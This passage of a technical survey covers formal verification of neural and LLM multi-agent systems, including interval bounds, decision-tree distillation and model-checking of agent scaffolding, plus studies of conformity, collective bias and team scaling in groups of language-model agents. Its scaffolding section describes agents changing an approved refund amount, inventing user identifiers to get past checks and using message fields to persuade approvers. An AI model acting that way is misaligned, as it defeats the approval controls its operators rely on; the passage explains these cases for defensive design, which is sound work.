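Three agents with 100 units each, unrolled over 10 steps, need 3 × 100 × 10 = 3,000 yes-or-no variables, which have about 10<sup>903</sup> combinations. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is NP-complete even for a single ReLU network that acts only once, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) recall in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

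Actual checks of several agents have used much smaller networks. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) checked groups of two and four agents that had to reach landmarks on a plane. The agents had recurrent networks, which carry some numbers from one step to the next as memory. Each network had two layers of eight units, so four agents added 64 yes-or-no variables per step. The properties had time limits of up to nine steps, and computing time grew almost exponentially with the limit.

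### Bounds that widen with every step

A much faster method computes only a range for each unit. If the inputs to a layer lie between *l* and *u*, the weighted sums lie between

*W*<sup>+</sup>*l* + *W*<sup>−</sup>*u* + *b*  and  *W*<sup>+</sup>*u* + *W*<sup>−</sup>*l* + *b*

where *W*<sup>+</sup> contains the positive weights, *W*<sup>−</sup> the negative ones, and *b* is a constant that the layer adds. The true value is always within this range. If the whole range is safe, the property is proved. If part of it is unsafe, the answer is "unknown", because the true values may never reach that part.

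The ranges are often too wide because the method does not account for how quantities depend on each other. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> both lie between −1 and 1, and two units compute *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. Each result lies between −2 and 2, so the method gives a range of −4 to 4 for their sum. But *x*<sub>2</sub> cancels out, so the sum is 2*x*<sub>1</sub>, which lies between −2 and 2.

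When agents act repeatedly, these errors add up. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has a memory *z*, which starts at 0. At each step, the network receives two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

*z*<sub>new</sub> = max(0, max(0, *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>) − max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) + *z*<sub>old</sub>)

The first inner term is never larger than the second, so *z* stays at 0 forever. But the first term can be as high as 1 and the second as low as 0, so by this method *z* could rise by 1 at every step. The method can prove that *z* is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three. After 100 steps, its upper limit on *z* would be 100. In a group, each agent's actions affect what the others observe, so an overly wide range for one agent also widens the ranges of the others.

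More precise methods express each unit's bounds as linear functions of the original inputs, which lets terms like *x*<sub>2</sub> cancel but takes more memory. To spread the work across two graphics processors, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of these bounds with simple ranges. On standard test networks, this made almost no difference with two layers, but it shifted the results by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. Unrolling a two-layer policy over ten steps produces a network of at least 20 layers.

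Verifiers therefore combine ranges with an exact search. If a unit's range lies entirely above or entirely below zero, its yes-or-no variable has only one possible value, and the solver can leave it out. Hosseini and colleagues used this combination on a simulated lunar lander controlled by a single network with 64 recurrent units. They checked three limits on the lander's tilt at each step. Ranges alone settled all three for the first two steps and one for the third, but none after that. At step 10, exact search alone took 23 to 37 minutes, and the combined method took 7 to 9.

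### With and without a time limit

These checks cover a fixed number of steps. Many environments are non-deterministic, meaning the same actions can have different outcomes, for example because of wind. A property must then hold for every possible outcome. Hosseini and colleagues proved that checking this is decidable for any property with a time limit, provided linear constraints can describe the networks and the environment. Unrolling produces a finite list of constraints, and a solver can always determine whether they have a solution, although this may take far too long.

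Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable. The row of agents that simulates a Turing machine gains memory with each added agent, but here a single agent can be enough, because one real number has unlimited digits and can store a tape of any length. Actual computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so there are finitely many possible states, but usually too many for this to help.

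Some properties can still be proved for runs of unlimited length. Hosseini and colleagues prove safety properties by finding an invariant. To refute a liveness property, they look for a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached its goal, since such a run can repeat that loop forever in the model.

They tried the first method on networks that balance a pole on a moving cart. For a network with two layers of 16 units, they proved in about 5 to 12 seconds that the pole stays balanced indefinitely. They quickly found violations for a network with one layer of 16 units. With one layer of 32 units, two of four checks were still unfinished after 10,000 seconds. The proof applies to a simplified model that replaces the curved functions in the physics with straight pieces. As printed, the formula also limits the pole's tilt in only one direction. That may be a misprint, but anyone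 relying on the proof would need to check it.

### Any number of neural agents

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends earlier work on robot swarms to agents that use neural networks. All agents are copies of one template. A neural network interprets each agent's observations, and ordinary written rules determine which actions the agent may then take. As in the swarm model, agents cannot tell how many others perform an action, but they may now have infinitely many states. Every property to be checked must have a time limit.

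To check a property of *m* agents, the computer models those *m* individually and represents all the others by one "zero-one agent", which records only which states are occupied. The next step depends on the form of the property:

- If the property must hold in **every run**, the computer checks the model with the zero-one agent. If the property holds there, it holds for every group of at least *m* + 1 agents. If it fails, there is no emergence threshold.
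- If the property only requires that **some run** exists, the computer finds the smallest group that can imitate the model with the zero-one agent for the required number of steps. If the property holds for that group, it holds for every larger one. If it fails, there is no threshold.

Kouvaros and colleagues tested this on a game in which agents guard a colony. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 points when it guards. Resting adds 1 point if someone is on guard, but if nobody is, everyone loses 3. An agent dies when it has no points left. The network determines from an agent's health whether the agent volunteers, and under the written rules a volunteer can either guard or rest.

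The property was that any two agents can both be alive after a given number of steps. For two steps, it holds for every group of at least two agents. For three, four and five steps, it holds only for groups of at least three. Three agents can take turns guarding indefinitely, but two agents who take turns lose one point between them at each step. After two steps they have 2 points each, so neither can guard again and survive.

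This threshold shows only that survival is possible. Kouvaros and colleagues also checked whether the agents survive in every run, which is usually what matters for safety. They found that this fails after a single step, because all the volunteers may decide to rest, and everyone then drops from 3 points to 0.

The experiment was also an easy test for the neural part of the method. The network had two hidden layers of four units. Its only input was the agent's health, which has five possible values, so a five-row table could have replaced it. Even so, directly checking six agents over four steps took more than an hour, compared with half a second for three agents.

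### Checking a decision tree instead of the network

If a network is too large to check, one can train a simpler policy to imitate it and check that instead. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) does this for simulated drones that search for three targets on a 20 by 20 grid. The drones move one cell at a time for up to 200 steps and send each other messages from a learned vocabulary of 128 codes.

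They recorded 100,000 decisions by the drones' networks and trained a decision tree for each drone to predict them. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the nearest target is within two cells, that ends in an action. Each tree had about 1,800 questions. In groups of five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 per cent of new cases. When the trees received only the drones' raw observations, without extra features such as distances and message counts, they matched the networks in 78.2 per cent of cases.

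Farooq and Iqbal then translated the trees into the language of PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. To avoid checking all joint states, they examined the drones in pairs and added up the pairs' collision probabilities. They modelled the other drones as behaving randomly, with frequencies estimated from simulations. For five drones, 16 of 18 properties met their thresholds, including all five safety properties. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent. In one of the two failures, the drones captured all three targets in only 43.8 per cent of runs, below the threshold of 50 per cent.

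These results hold for the trees, but a high rate of agreement between the trees and the networks does not show that they hold for the networks too. The measured rate is 97.9 per cent of decisions. If disagreements are independent, a tree and its network would agree throughout a 50-step run with one drone only about 35 per cent of the time (0.979<sup>50</sup>). With five drones, which make 250 decisions in that time, the trees and networks would agree throughout in only 0.5 per cent of runs.

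A tree that chooses a different action from its network does not necessarily cause a collision, and these disagreements are not independent. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68 per cent of them occurred where at least three other drones were within communication range, and only 7 per cent when another drone was within two cells. But they could not use this pattern in a proof. Their general formula adds the disagreement rate once for every step, so its upper limit on the probability of a collision is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. They acknowledge that this limit is uninformative, because no probability can exceed 1. The formula would guarantee the 1 per cent limit only if a tree disagreed with its network no more than about once in 28,600 decisions.

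They therefore ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes, and collisions occurred in 0.2 per cent of them. This is good evidence about the networks, but it comes from testing and does not depend on the trees. The developers could instead let the trees control the drones, which would remove the gap between the two policies. According to the model, this would reduce the share of runs in which the drones capture all the targets from 48.2 to 43.8 per cent.

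Even for the trees, the collision figure is an estimate, because it depends on the simulated frequencies for the other drones. Seven drones form 21 pairs, and the estimated total is 0.41 per cent. Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors of 0.08 percentage points per pair could add up to 1.68 points. That would raise the total to 2.09 per cent, more than twice the 1 per cent limit, although they state that it would remain well below that limit.

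The method worked less well when the drones sent lists of continuous numbers. Farooq and Iqbal tested two other designs of this kind, and the trees agreed with the networks only about 85 and 86 per cent of the time, while checking took around three hours instead of 52 minutes. The drones were about equally successful at their task under all three designs, so developers can sometimes make a policy easier to check with little loss of performance.

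### How large a network can be

An annual competition for verification tools gives an idea of the network sizes they can handle. Its benchmarks include networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A network can be in the benchmarks without anyone having proved much about it, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for an image classifier with about 3.8 million parameters.

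Most of these problems concern a small region around one input. For example, a problem might be to check whether the label of a particular photo could change if every pixel changed by up to 1/255. An agent's policy, however, has to be safe in every situation the agent can get into. One benchmark covers all states of some simple control tasks, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

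The sizes are also much smaller for transformers, the type of network that language models use. The competition's main transformer benchmark uses image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its designers made shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the largest in a series of test transformers had 265,000 parameters and took about 54 seconds per input. The same method certified the output of BERT-tiny, a language model with about 4 million parameters, for small regions around at least 27 of 30 inputs.

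A language model with 100 billion parameters is about 700 times as large as the largest network in the competition, and more than a million times as large as its small transformers. Faster computers alone would not close this gap, because there are too many possible inputs. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), someone who can only run the model would have to try every text up to the permitted length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10<sup>47</sup> texts of just ten tokens. A proof is feasible only if the set of inputs has structure that the verifier can exploit.

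Verification tools can also have bugs. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, but Ladner and colleagues recorded one case in which it gave a wrong answer or failed to provide a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second and had no such cases, while the tool in fourth place had 94. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to back up each "no violation" result with a proof that another program can check. Until then, it is sensible to check any result that matters with at least two independent tools.

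### Checking the software around a language model

Developers can prove useful properties of a group of LLM agents without verifying the language model. The model only produces text. Ordinary software, often called scaffolding, turns this text into messages to other agents and into tool calls, which are requests to run a program that, for example, sends an email or pays a refund. Like a shield, this software can refuse a request. Developers can model-check the scaffolding by assuming that the language model may produce any text at any time. Whatever they prove then holds for every language model, even one an attacker has manipulated.

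Suppose one agent proposes refunds, a second agent approves them, and the software pays them. The requirement is that the software never pays an amount that the second agent has not approved. If the software records only that an approval has arrived, a model checker will find a violation in four steps:

1. The first agent proposes a refund of $10.
2. The second agent approves it.
3. The first agent changes the amount to $1,000.
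4. The software pays $1,000.

To prevent this, each approval can name the order and the amount, and the software can pay only if both match. The model checker then finds no violation, even though it still allows both agents to send any message in any order.

Developers can check three parts of such a system in this way:

| Part | What they can prove | What they cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Message protocol | Every request ends in an answer or a time-out | That the answer is true or sensible |
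| Permissions | No group of agents can combine its permissions to reach a forbidden capability | That agents use their permitted capabilities well |
| Tool calls | The software makes no payment without a matching approval | That the approved payment is justified |

The message protocol needs the time-out because a language model may never reply, and the software can guarantee progress only if it can continue or cancel the request by itself. To check permissions, the developers can run Spera's closure procedure on the agents' pooled capabilities, regardless of the language model's size.

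The proofs hold only if every action passes through the software. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on a computer where the payment password is stored can make payments without asking for approval. The software also should not rely on the model for facts that matter to security. If it takes the customer's identity from the login, agents can no longer get past its checks by inventing user identifiers, a method that Dantas and colleagues describe.

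Checking a message's format does not check its meaning. An agent can put a customer's address in the "reason" field of a refund request, or use that field to persuade the agent receiving the request to approve it. If a secret must not leave the company, the safest rule is to prevent every agent that can read the secret, directly or through messages from other agents, from sending data outside. Developers can verify that rule, but it prevents those agents from doing legitimate work that involves contacting customers.

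The refund software would still meet its requirement if the second agent approved every request. Someone has to measure that agent's behaviour to find out how often it approves refunds it should reject.

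## Predicting a group from measurements of one agent

A tester can find out how often an agent approves refunds it should reject by sending it test requests. If the agent's decision also depends on what other agents have done, the tester has to repeat the measurement for each thing they might have done. The result is a response function, the measured probability of each action of an agent, given what the other agents have done. The tester can use it to predict what a whole group will do:

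1. Decide what an agent can observe about the others, for example how many of them support each of two opinions.
2. Put one agent in each of these situations, usually many times, and record how often it takes each action.
3. Build a population model. Either simulated agents act at random with the measured probabilities, or equations track the share of agents in each state. The second kind is a mean-field model.
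4. Use the model to predict what groups of various sizes will do from various starting points.
5. Run some real groups and compare.

The tester runs only one agent, but each prompt describes what other agents have done, so the measurements show how the agent responds to others. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, point out that a language model responds to a prompt in the same way whether a tester or a real group produced it, whereas people may act differently in a laboratory. The measurements therefore apply to the group only if the test prompts contain everything that the agent would see there. Baumann and Starnini queried their model 200 times per situation, which gives a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points.

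### A bias that first moves do not show

In the naming game, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Researchers use the game to study how conventions arise without anyone imposing them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a language model play it. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each had a memory of its last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

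With ten letters to choose from, the groups always agreed on one, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. In theory every letter should win equally often, but some won far more often than others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. In its first interaction, Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50 per cent, but groups of the same model favoured M.

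The researchers traced the difference to the agents' third interaction. After one success, an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after one failure, it almost always switched to its partner's. In both cases it treated the two letters alike. But an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next with probability 0.848. An unbiased agent with the two letters swapped in its memory would choose Q with the same probability, but the measured figure was 0.451. Averaged over the eight memories likely at this stage, the probability of choosing M was 0.563. Agents then met M more often, so those that played it succeeded more often and kept playing it.

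Each of the eight probabilities describes a single agent, and together they are enough to show which letter has the advantage. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that one cannot easily deduce the group's bias from isolated agents, which is true of agents with an empty memory, the only case a test in isolation would cover. The agents were unbiased only in their first moves, and their policy was already biased in the situations that arise after an agent has met others.

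The bias also affects how easily a group gives up a convention. The researchers added agents that always played the other letter and measured what share of the group they had to make up to convert everyone else. It ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on Q switched to M without any such agents.

### From a table of responses to groups of any size

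Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured the complete response function for games with two words. Each interaction has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five interactions can be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 memory states. For each state, the researchers recorded the probabilities that the language model assigned to the two words, so they didn't need to sample repeatedly. They did this for four models and eleven word pairs, most of them socially sensitive. Simulated agents then chose words at random according to these probabilities, which let the researchers run each game 1,000 times without querying the model again.

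Interaction changed the agents' initial bias in three ways, all of which occurred in groups of Llama 3.1 agents:

| Word pair | One agent's first choice | Groups of 24 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | Leans towards "Mexican" | Lean further towards "Mexican" | Amplified |
| White, African | Neutral | Favour "African" | Created |
| straight, gay | Leans towards "straight" | Favour "gay" | Reversed |

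Agents with nearly the same first choices could also form groups with opposite biases. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

The outcome also depended on group size. The reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of at least six, so a trial with four agents would have given the wrong prediction for larger groups. In a small group, a word that happens to do well in the first few interactions can quickly take over. As groups get larger, such accidents tend to cancel out, and the word that the response function favours wins more reliably. Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall" reached the same outcome in every run, even in groups of two. For Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White", chance still affected the outcome in groups of up to about 10,000.

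These sizes are estimates from simulations, unlike the emergence thresholds that Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved for robot swarms. Even if all 1,000 runs end the same way, the true rate of exceptions could be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

#### The mean-field equation

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation for each memory state *k*:

d*x*<sub>k</sub>/d*t* = −*x*<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub> *P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*)

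Here *x*<sub>k</sub> is the share of agents in state *k*, and *P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*) is the probability, taken directly from the response table, that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. The first term removes agents from state *k*, because every interaction updates an agent's memory. The second adds the agents that arrive in state *k*, weighting each kind of meeting by how often it occurs. There are 1,365 equations regardless of group size, but they are exact only for an infinitely large group.

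The equations also show which conventions can last. Suppose all agents remember only one word, and a few of them then deviate. The deviation dies out if the largest eigenvalue calculated from the equations is negative, which makes the convention stable, and grows if it is positive. For Llama agents, the values are 0.255 for "straight" and −0.060 for "gay", so a large group cannot stay with "straight", the word its members initially prefer. For "less" and "more", both values are positive, and large groups of Llama agents did fail to agree in the simulations. For GPT-4o, both conventions are stable for all eleven word pairs, so the outcome depends on the group's starting state.

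To check the tables, the researchers ran real groups of language models for three of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, with 20 or 50 runs for each group size. The results closely matched the simulations. They also compared the probabilities in one table with the text the model wrote in 64 memory states. Four probabilities differed significantly at the 5 per cent level, and about three would be expected to do so by chance. This is good evidence that the tables describe the agents correctly, although only simulations support the results for the largest groups.

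### When a group can get stuck

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied when conformity can keep a group at an opinion that its members would not otherwise choose. Each of 50 copies of a language model supports one of two opinions, A or B. A program repeatedly picks one agent at random, lists the opinions of the other 49 and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory and do not see their own previous answer. Each agent's choice therefore depends on a single number,

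*m* = (*N*<sub>A</sub> − *N*<sub>B</sub>) / *N*

which ranges from −1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A. The researchers measured the response function for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Almost all the results fitted one formula for the probability that an agent chooses A:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and *h* measures how much the agent leans towards A. If β is 2 and *h* is 0.1, an agent that sees an even split chooses A about 60 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the group supports B, the agent chooses A about 6 per cent of the time.

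A large group stops changing when the agents' average answer matches the opinion that the group already has:

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]

With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, this equation has three solutions, at about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. The middle one is a tipping point. A group that starts above it ends up almost entirely with A, while one that starts below it, with more than about 60 per cent support for B, ends up almost entirely with B, even though every agent leans towards A.

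With *h* = 0.4, only a solution near 1 remains. Even if everyone starts with B, an agent at first chooses A about 8 per cent of the time. As some agents switch, the others become more likely to follow, until almost the whole group supports A.

The boundary between these two cases is the bias at which the tipping point and the solution near −1 merge and disappear:

*h*<sub>c</sub> = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

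where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this gives 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A bias of 0.1 therefore permits lock-in and a bias of 0.4 does not. For β = 3, the boundary rises to about 0.43, so agents that follow the majority more strongly can get stuck even with a bias of 0.4. If β is 1 or less, lock-in is impossible. In a finite group, chance will eventually end any lock-in, but that can take extremely long.

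#### How well the boundary predicted real groups

De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary on 20 random opinion pairs for each model. For each pair, they started ten groups with 95 per cent of the agents holding the opinion the model did not favour. Groups inside the predicted region generally stayed there, and groups outside it generally returned to the favoured opinion. The researchers plot this result but give no error rate. The region contained more than 60 per cent of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

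They also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. In one trial, 35 stubborn agents shifted a group of 50 from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", and the group did not shift back after they left. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", a pair outside the region for this model, a group returned to its original opinion even after an influx of 225 stubborn agents.

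The formula also predicts how many stubborn agents are needed to tip a group. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, about 15 stubborn supporters of B could tip a group of 50 from A to B, and about 6 stubborn supporters of A could tip it back. Across models and opinion pairs, the observed tipping points clustered around the predicted ones.

#### What "misaligned" means here

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it ends up with the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. This definition does not refer to human values. Their 100 pairs include cats and dogs, coffee and tea, and pizza and pasta. A group that leans towards pizza but gets stuck on pasta does no harm. Most of the other pairs are political questions on which people disagree. If a model leaned towards a harmful opinion, a group that got stuck on the harmless one would count as misaligned.

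The experiments show that conformity can override a group's own preference. They did not test whether the agents were individually aligned, so they do not establish the paper's conclusion that individually aligned agents became unsafe. Even the bias *h* comes from prompts that list other agents' opinions, so it need not match what an agent would choose alone. But testers could also apply the method to decisions that matter. If a panel of agents votes on refunds, a tester could measure β and *h* for "approve" and "reject" on a request that breaks the rules, and work out whether the panel could get stuck on approving it.

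The measurements should use the exact prompt that the agents in the group will receive. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of the introduction to the list of opinions. The curve stayed S-shaped, but β and *h* changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary.

#### Whether conformity depends on the size of the group

The response function can change as a group grows. When De Marzo and colleagues increased the group from 20 to 500 agents, β stayed about the same or rose, while the bias tended to shrink. Larger groups may therefore get stuck more easily.

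An earlier study by De Marzo and two other researchers found that β falls as groups grow. For Llama 3 70B, it dropped to 1 at about 50 agents, beyond which the group could no longer reach a consensus. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this limit to perception. In that analysis, agents recognised a strong majority in a list of any length but became worse at recognising a narrow one as the list grew. If so, telling agents the totals instead of listing every opinion should weaken the effect of group size.

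Other experiments found no effect of group size. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 55 to 65 per cent of agents conformed in groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40, with no consistent trend. However, the prompt told dissenting agents to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so the experiment partly measured how well they followed that instruction. Since these studies used different models and prompts, a tester cannot assume a response function measured at one group size holds at another.

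### Agents that see only their contacts

In the naming game and the opinion experiments, every agent could meet or see every other. On a social network, an agent sees only the accounts it follows. Baumann and Starnini simulated 1,000 agents, each using the small open model Mistral 7B to decide whether to share a political post. They prompted each agent to maximise engagement and told it how many of its contacts had already shared the post. An agent that declined could decide again whenever more of its contacts shared the post.

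Agents with more contacts shared a post more often even when the same fraction of their contacts had shared it, contrary to the many theories of how behaviour spreads that assume people respond to this fraction. An agent shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. The content mattered most for agents with few contacts. With one of three contacts sharing, an agent shared a post supporting gun ownership 82 per cent of the time, but each of the other three posts at most 23 per cent of the time.

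The researchers compared a prediction from a response function that depended on both the number of contacts and the number who had shared with one that averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts, so that only the fraction mattered. The first closely followed the real groups of language models, including the share of initial posters needed to start a large cascade, although two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. The second predicted that large cascades would start more easily than they did for three posts. For the gun post, on a network where agents had two contacts on average, it failed to predict a cascade that reached about 73 per cent of agents after 1.6 per cent had posted initially.

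Prediction is therefore still possible on a structured network, but it requires more measurements. Baumann and Starnini measured 147 different numbers of contacts, up to 155. At 200 queries for each combination, this took more than two million queries per post. They could then predict cascades on other networks without querying the model again, as long as they had already measured every agent's number of contacts. The study covers one small model and four posts, and its agents do not remember having declined before.

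### Too many situations to measure

A complete table quickly becomes impractical as the agent's memory or the number of words grows. In the naming game with two words, an agent that remembers ten interactions instead of five has about 1.4 million memory states instead of 1,365. With ten words and a memory of five interactions, it has about 10 billion. Researchers can measure a sample of these states and estimate the rest, but they may miss the few in which the agent behaves unexpectedly.

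Mixed populations add situations, because an agent's response may depend on who holds an opinion as well as on how many do. In a group of 50 identical agents, each agent can see 50 different counts of support for A among the others. If the group contains 25 agents of each of two kinds, and an agent can tell them apart, it can see 25 × 26 = 650 combinations. The tester has to measure both kinds, which makes 1,300 situations in total.

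*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reviews evidence that models agree more often with peers that share their assigned persona and adopt wrong answers more often from sources similar to themselves. The effect of dissent can depend on the task. A small share of correct answers among the peers reduced conformity on visual tasks, but a single correct ally increased it on multiple-choice questions in most of the models tested.

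When agents exchange free text, nobody can list everything that an agent might read. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied 9,600 groups, usually of 32 agents, that discussed a mathematics problem or a political statement for eight rounds. Each agent had its own persona or expertise, and its prompt marked each incoming message as coming from a friendly or an unfriendly connection. The researchers reduced each agent's opinion to one of two values, then used the changes of opinion in the groups to estimate how strongly agents influenced one another.

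Given only the initial opinions, their model predicted the course of discussions on new questions better than all the standard methods they compared it with. It also worked on types of network they had not used to fit it. However, they had to run many groups to fit the model, so it does not predict a group from measurements of one agent. With it, a developer can test some questions and networks instead of all of them. Reducing messages to two opinions also discards their content, so the model could not predict, for example, whether an agent would reveal a secret.

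### Predicting how well a team will perform

When agents work together on a complex task, such as researching a company or fixing software, even a list of opinions doesn't fully describe what each agent responds to. Researchers have therefore tried to predict a team's success from a few summary measures, such as how well one agent does alone and how many agents there are.

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied only the size of the team. One to eight copies of a model took turns in a discussion, and the first agent then gave the final answer. Teams of small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did worse than a single agent. For larger models, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the number of agents increased, with a peak that depended on the task and the model.

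Longer discussions could have caused the decline by giving the model more text to read. To rule this out, the researchers padded all discussions to the same length. With Qwen2.5 72B, accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 60.8 per cent with two agents to 72.5 per cent with four, then fell to 64.7 per cent with eight. But each result comes from only 17 questions, each run three times. The scores were 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

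Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, attempted a more general prediction. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, using a single agent and four kinds of team, in 260 configurations in all. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In centralised teams, one agent directed the others, and in decentralised teams, agents debated as equals. In hybrid teams, one agent directed the others, which could also communicate with each other. All configurations had the same computing budget.

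The best result was on financial analysis, where centralised teams raised the average success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. The agents could research regulation, company filings and operations separately. The worst was on planning how to craft items in the game *Minecraft*, where independent teams lowered the rate from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent, a relative loss of 70.0 per cent. Each step depended on the one before, so dividing the work mostly created more messages.

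Kim and colleagues used these results to fit a formula with 20 parameters. Its inputs include the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the success rate of a single agent, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages. The coordination measures come from running teams, so this is not purely a prediction from one agent either.

#### How accurate the predictions were

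On configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back, the formula explained about 37 per cent of the variation in success rates, or 41 per cent with a different measure of capability. It was better at ranking the arrangements, and picked the best of the five in 87 per cent of held-out cases, compared with 54 per cent for a model based on capability alone and 20 per cent for picking at random.

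The single agent's success rate contributed little to these predictions. A formula using only capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0 per cent of the variation in held-out cases. Adding the coordination measures raised this to 36.3 per cent, and then adding the single agent's success rate lowered it to 35.8 per cent. The full formula, which also includes interactions between these factors, reached 37.3 per cent. These differences are tiny compared with the variation between rounds of testing, which had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Each of the six sets of tasks also has a different number of tools, so the number of tools may partly serve to identify the task set, which would not help predict results on a new one.

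Kim and colleagues also offer a simple rule, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The financial and planning tasks fit this rule, but the office and command-line tasks do not. A single agent succeeded on 62.9 per cent of office tasks, but decentralised teams did slightly better. On command-line tasks, centralised teams did worse than a single agent, even though the single agent succeeded only 34.4 per cent of the time.

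Mixed teams are also hard to predict. On web research, a decentralised team of two copies of GPT-5 and one of the weaker GPT-5 nano scored 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a decentralised team made up only of GPT-5. But when GPT-5 directed copies of GPT-5 nano, the team scored only 19 per cent, 15 points less than a centralised team made up only of GPT-5.

The held-out cases came from the same models and sets of tasks as the rest of the data. Kim and colleagues also tried the formula on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using the web research tasks. Its predictions were off by 7.7 percentage points on average. Because the three models had the same capability score, the formula predicted the same results for each, with hybrid teams doing best at 56 per cent. But a centralised or decentralised team did best with every model. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid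 team reached only 39 per cent, below the 45 per cent reached by a single agent.

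## Agents that keep learning and partners not known in advance

A proof about an agent's network, or a table of its measured responses, describes the policy the agent had when it was checked. If the agent keeps learning in use, each update changes that policy slightly, and the result of the check is no longer guaranteed to hold. The agent's partners may be learning too, in which case each agent changes in response to the others.

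Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by freezing the policy before release, or by repeating the check after every update if it takes only seconds. They can also use a shield, which remains valid whatever the agent learns. Otherwise, they have to reason about the learning rule, which determines how experience changes the policy. This means treating a learning agent as one with a fixed rule and a very large memory. The group's behaviour still follows from the agents' rules, the rules of interaction and the starting state, but the state now includes every number that learning can change.

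### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

In a simple example by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, two players learn to play rock-paper-scissors. A win earns 1 point and a loss costs 1. A tie earns one player ε points and costs the other ε, so the two scores always add up to zero. Each player chooses its moves at random, with probabilities that change according to

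d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>i</sub> (*u*<sub>i</sub> − *ū*)

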